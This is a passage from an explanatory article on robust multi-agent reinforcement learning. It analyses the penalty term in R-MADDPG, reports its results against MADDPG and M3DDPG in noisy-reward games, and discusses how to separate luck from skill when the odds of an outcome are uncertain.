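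The penalty is the squared difference between the predicted reward *x* and the observed reward *r*, multiplied by a weight *η*. It takes the place of a hard limit on the uncertainty set. If the nature network minimizes the average of *x* + *η*(*x* − *r*)², it should settle at

$$x=\bar r-\frac{1}{2\eta}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average observed reward. At *η* = 1 the prediction is 0.5 below the average, and at *η* = 0.01 it is 50 below. That fits what Zhang and colleagues found in practice: weights of 0.001 or 0.01 were too weak to keep the network within the uncertainty set, and weights from 0.1 to 1 generally worked well.

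The formula also gives a reason to doubt the method. A network that fitted it perfectly would subtract the same amount from every reward, which doesn't change the best policy as long as the agents cannot end an episode early. Any advantage would then have to come from the average $\bar r$, which is less noisy than the individual rewards.

### Experiments with noisy rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested R-MADDPG in four simple two-dimensional games. They made the rewards noisy by drawing each one from a truncated bell curve centred on the true reward. They compared it with ordinary MADDPG and, in two of the games, with M3DDPG, which guards against changes in the opponents' policies but not in the rewards.

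In keep-away, an agent tries to reach a target while an adversary, which does not know where the target is, tries to push it away. This table gives the average number of steps per episode that the agent spent on the target, against an adversary trained with R-MADDPG:

| Noise level | MADDPG | M3DDPG | R-MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 16.8 | 16.7 | 5.2 |
| **1** | 6.2 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| **2** | 3.6 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
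| **3** | 1.3 | 1.4 | 5.3 |

The 95% confidence intervals range from about ±1.4 to ±3.1. R-MADDPG is clearly better at the highest noise level, about equal to M3DDPG at level 1, and far worse without noise. It also does better with a little noise than with none, which worst-case planning does not explain.

The results in the other games were less dramatic. When three agents had to occupy three landmarks, all three methods succeeded almost every time without noise, but only R-MADDPG kept a high success rate under strong noise. In a game of deception at the highest noise level, R-MADDPG agents reached the target 73% of the time against an R-MADDPG adversary, while MADDPG agents reached it 61% of the time. In a predator-prey game at the same noise level, MADDPG predators touched R-MADDPG prey 2.78 times per episode and MADDPG prey 3.20 times, but this difference is much smaller than the reported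 spreads of more than 1.5.

The NeurIPS reviewers noticed the poor result without noise in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020). One pointed out that nobody entering a new environment knows how noisy its rewards will be, so it is hard to tell when the method would help. Another wanted more tests of the nature network, such as a comparison with agents trained on the lowest reward in the permitted range.

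That comparison would have been useful, because the noise in these experiments differs from the uncertainty in Wald's problem. The noise averages to zero, so it changes neither the expected reward of any action nor the best policy. Agents do not use their rewards when choosing actions, so the noise affects them only during training. The experiments therefore show that R-MADDPG can learn well from noisy rewards. They do not test how it performs when the real world's expected rewards or transition probabilities differ from those in training, which was the problem with the racing cars. Comparing R-MADDPG with a version whose nature network predicts average rewards, without lowering them, would show how much the pessimism contributes.

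### Luck when the odds are unknown

With known odds, an analyst can subtract the luck of each chance move from the result, as in the Pluribus experiment. With only a range of odds, the subtraction no longer has a single answer. Suppose a player takes the risky action, no disaster happens, and the payoff is 10:

| | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected payoff of the risky action** | 7 | 1 |
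| **Luck in a payoff of 10** | 3 | 9 |
| **Gain from choosing risky over safe** | 3 | −3 |

The player could have got the payoff of 10 by making a good choice and being a little lucky, or by making a bad choice and being very lucky.

Using the worst-case odds does not solve this, because a luck correction with the wrong odds is biased, as in the two-card game. If the true probability is 0.1, a correction with *q* = 0.3 gives an average payoff of 1, when the player's actual average is 7.

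The adversary does not explain a disaster either. It exists only in the player's planning, while the odds of the disaster came from a real process and may have been far from the worst case. To separate luck from skill, an analyst has to estimate those odds. If *q* stays the same and 1,000 risky actions lead to 100 disasters, a 95% confidence interval for *q* runs from about 0.08 to 0.12. Throughout that range, the risky action was the better choice, with a value between 6.4 and 7.6, and luck accounted for between 2.4 and 3.6 of a payoff of 10.
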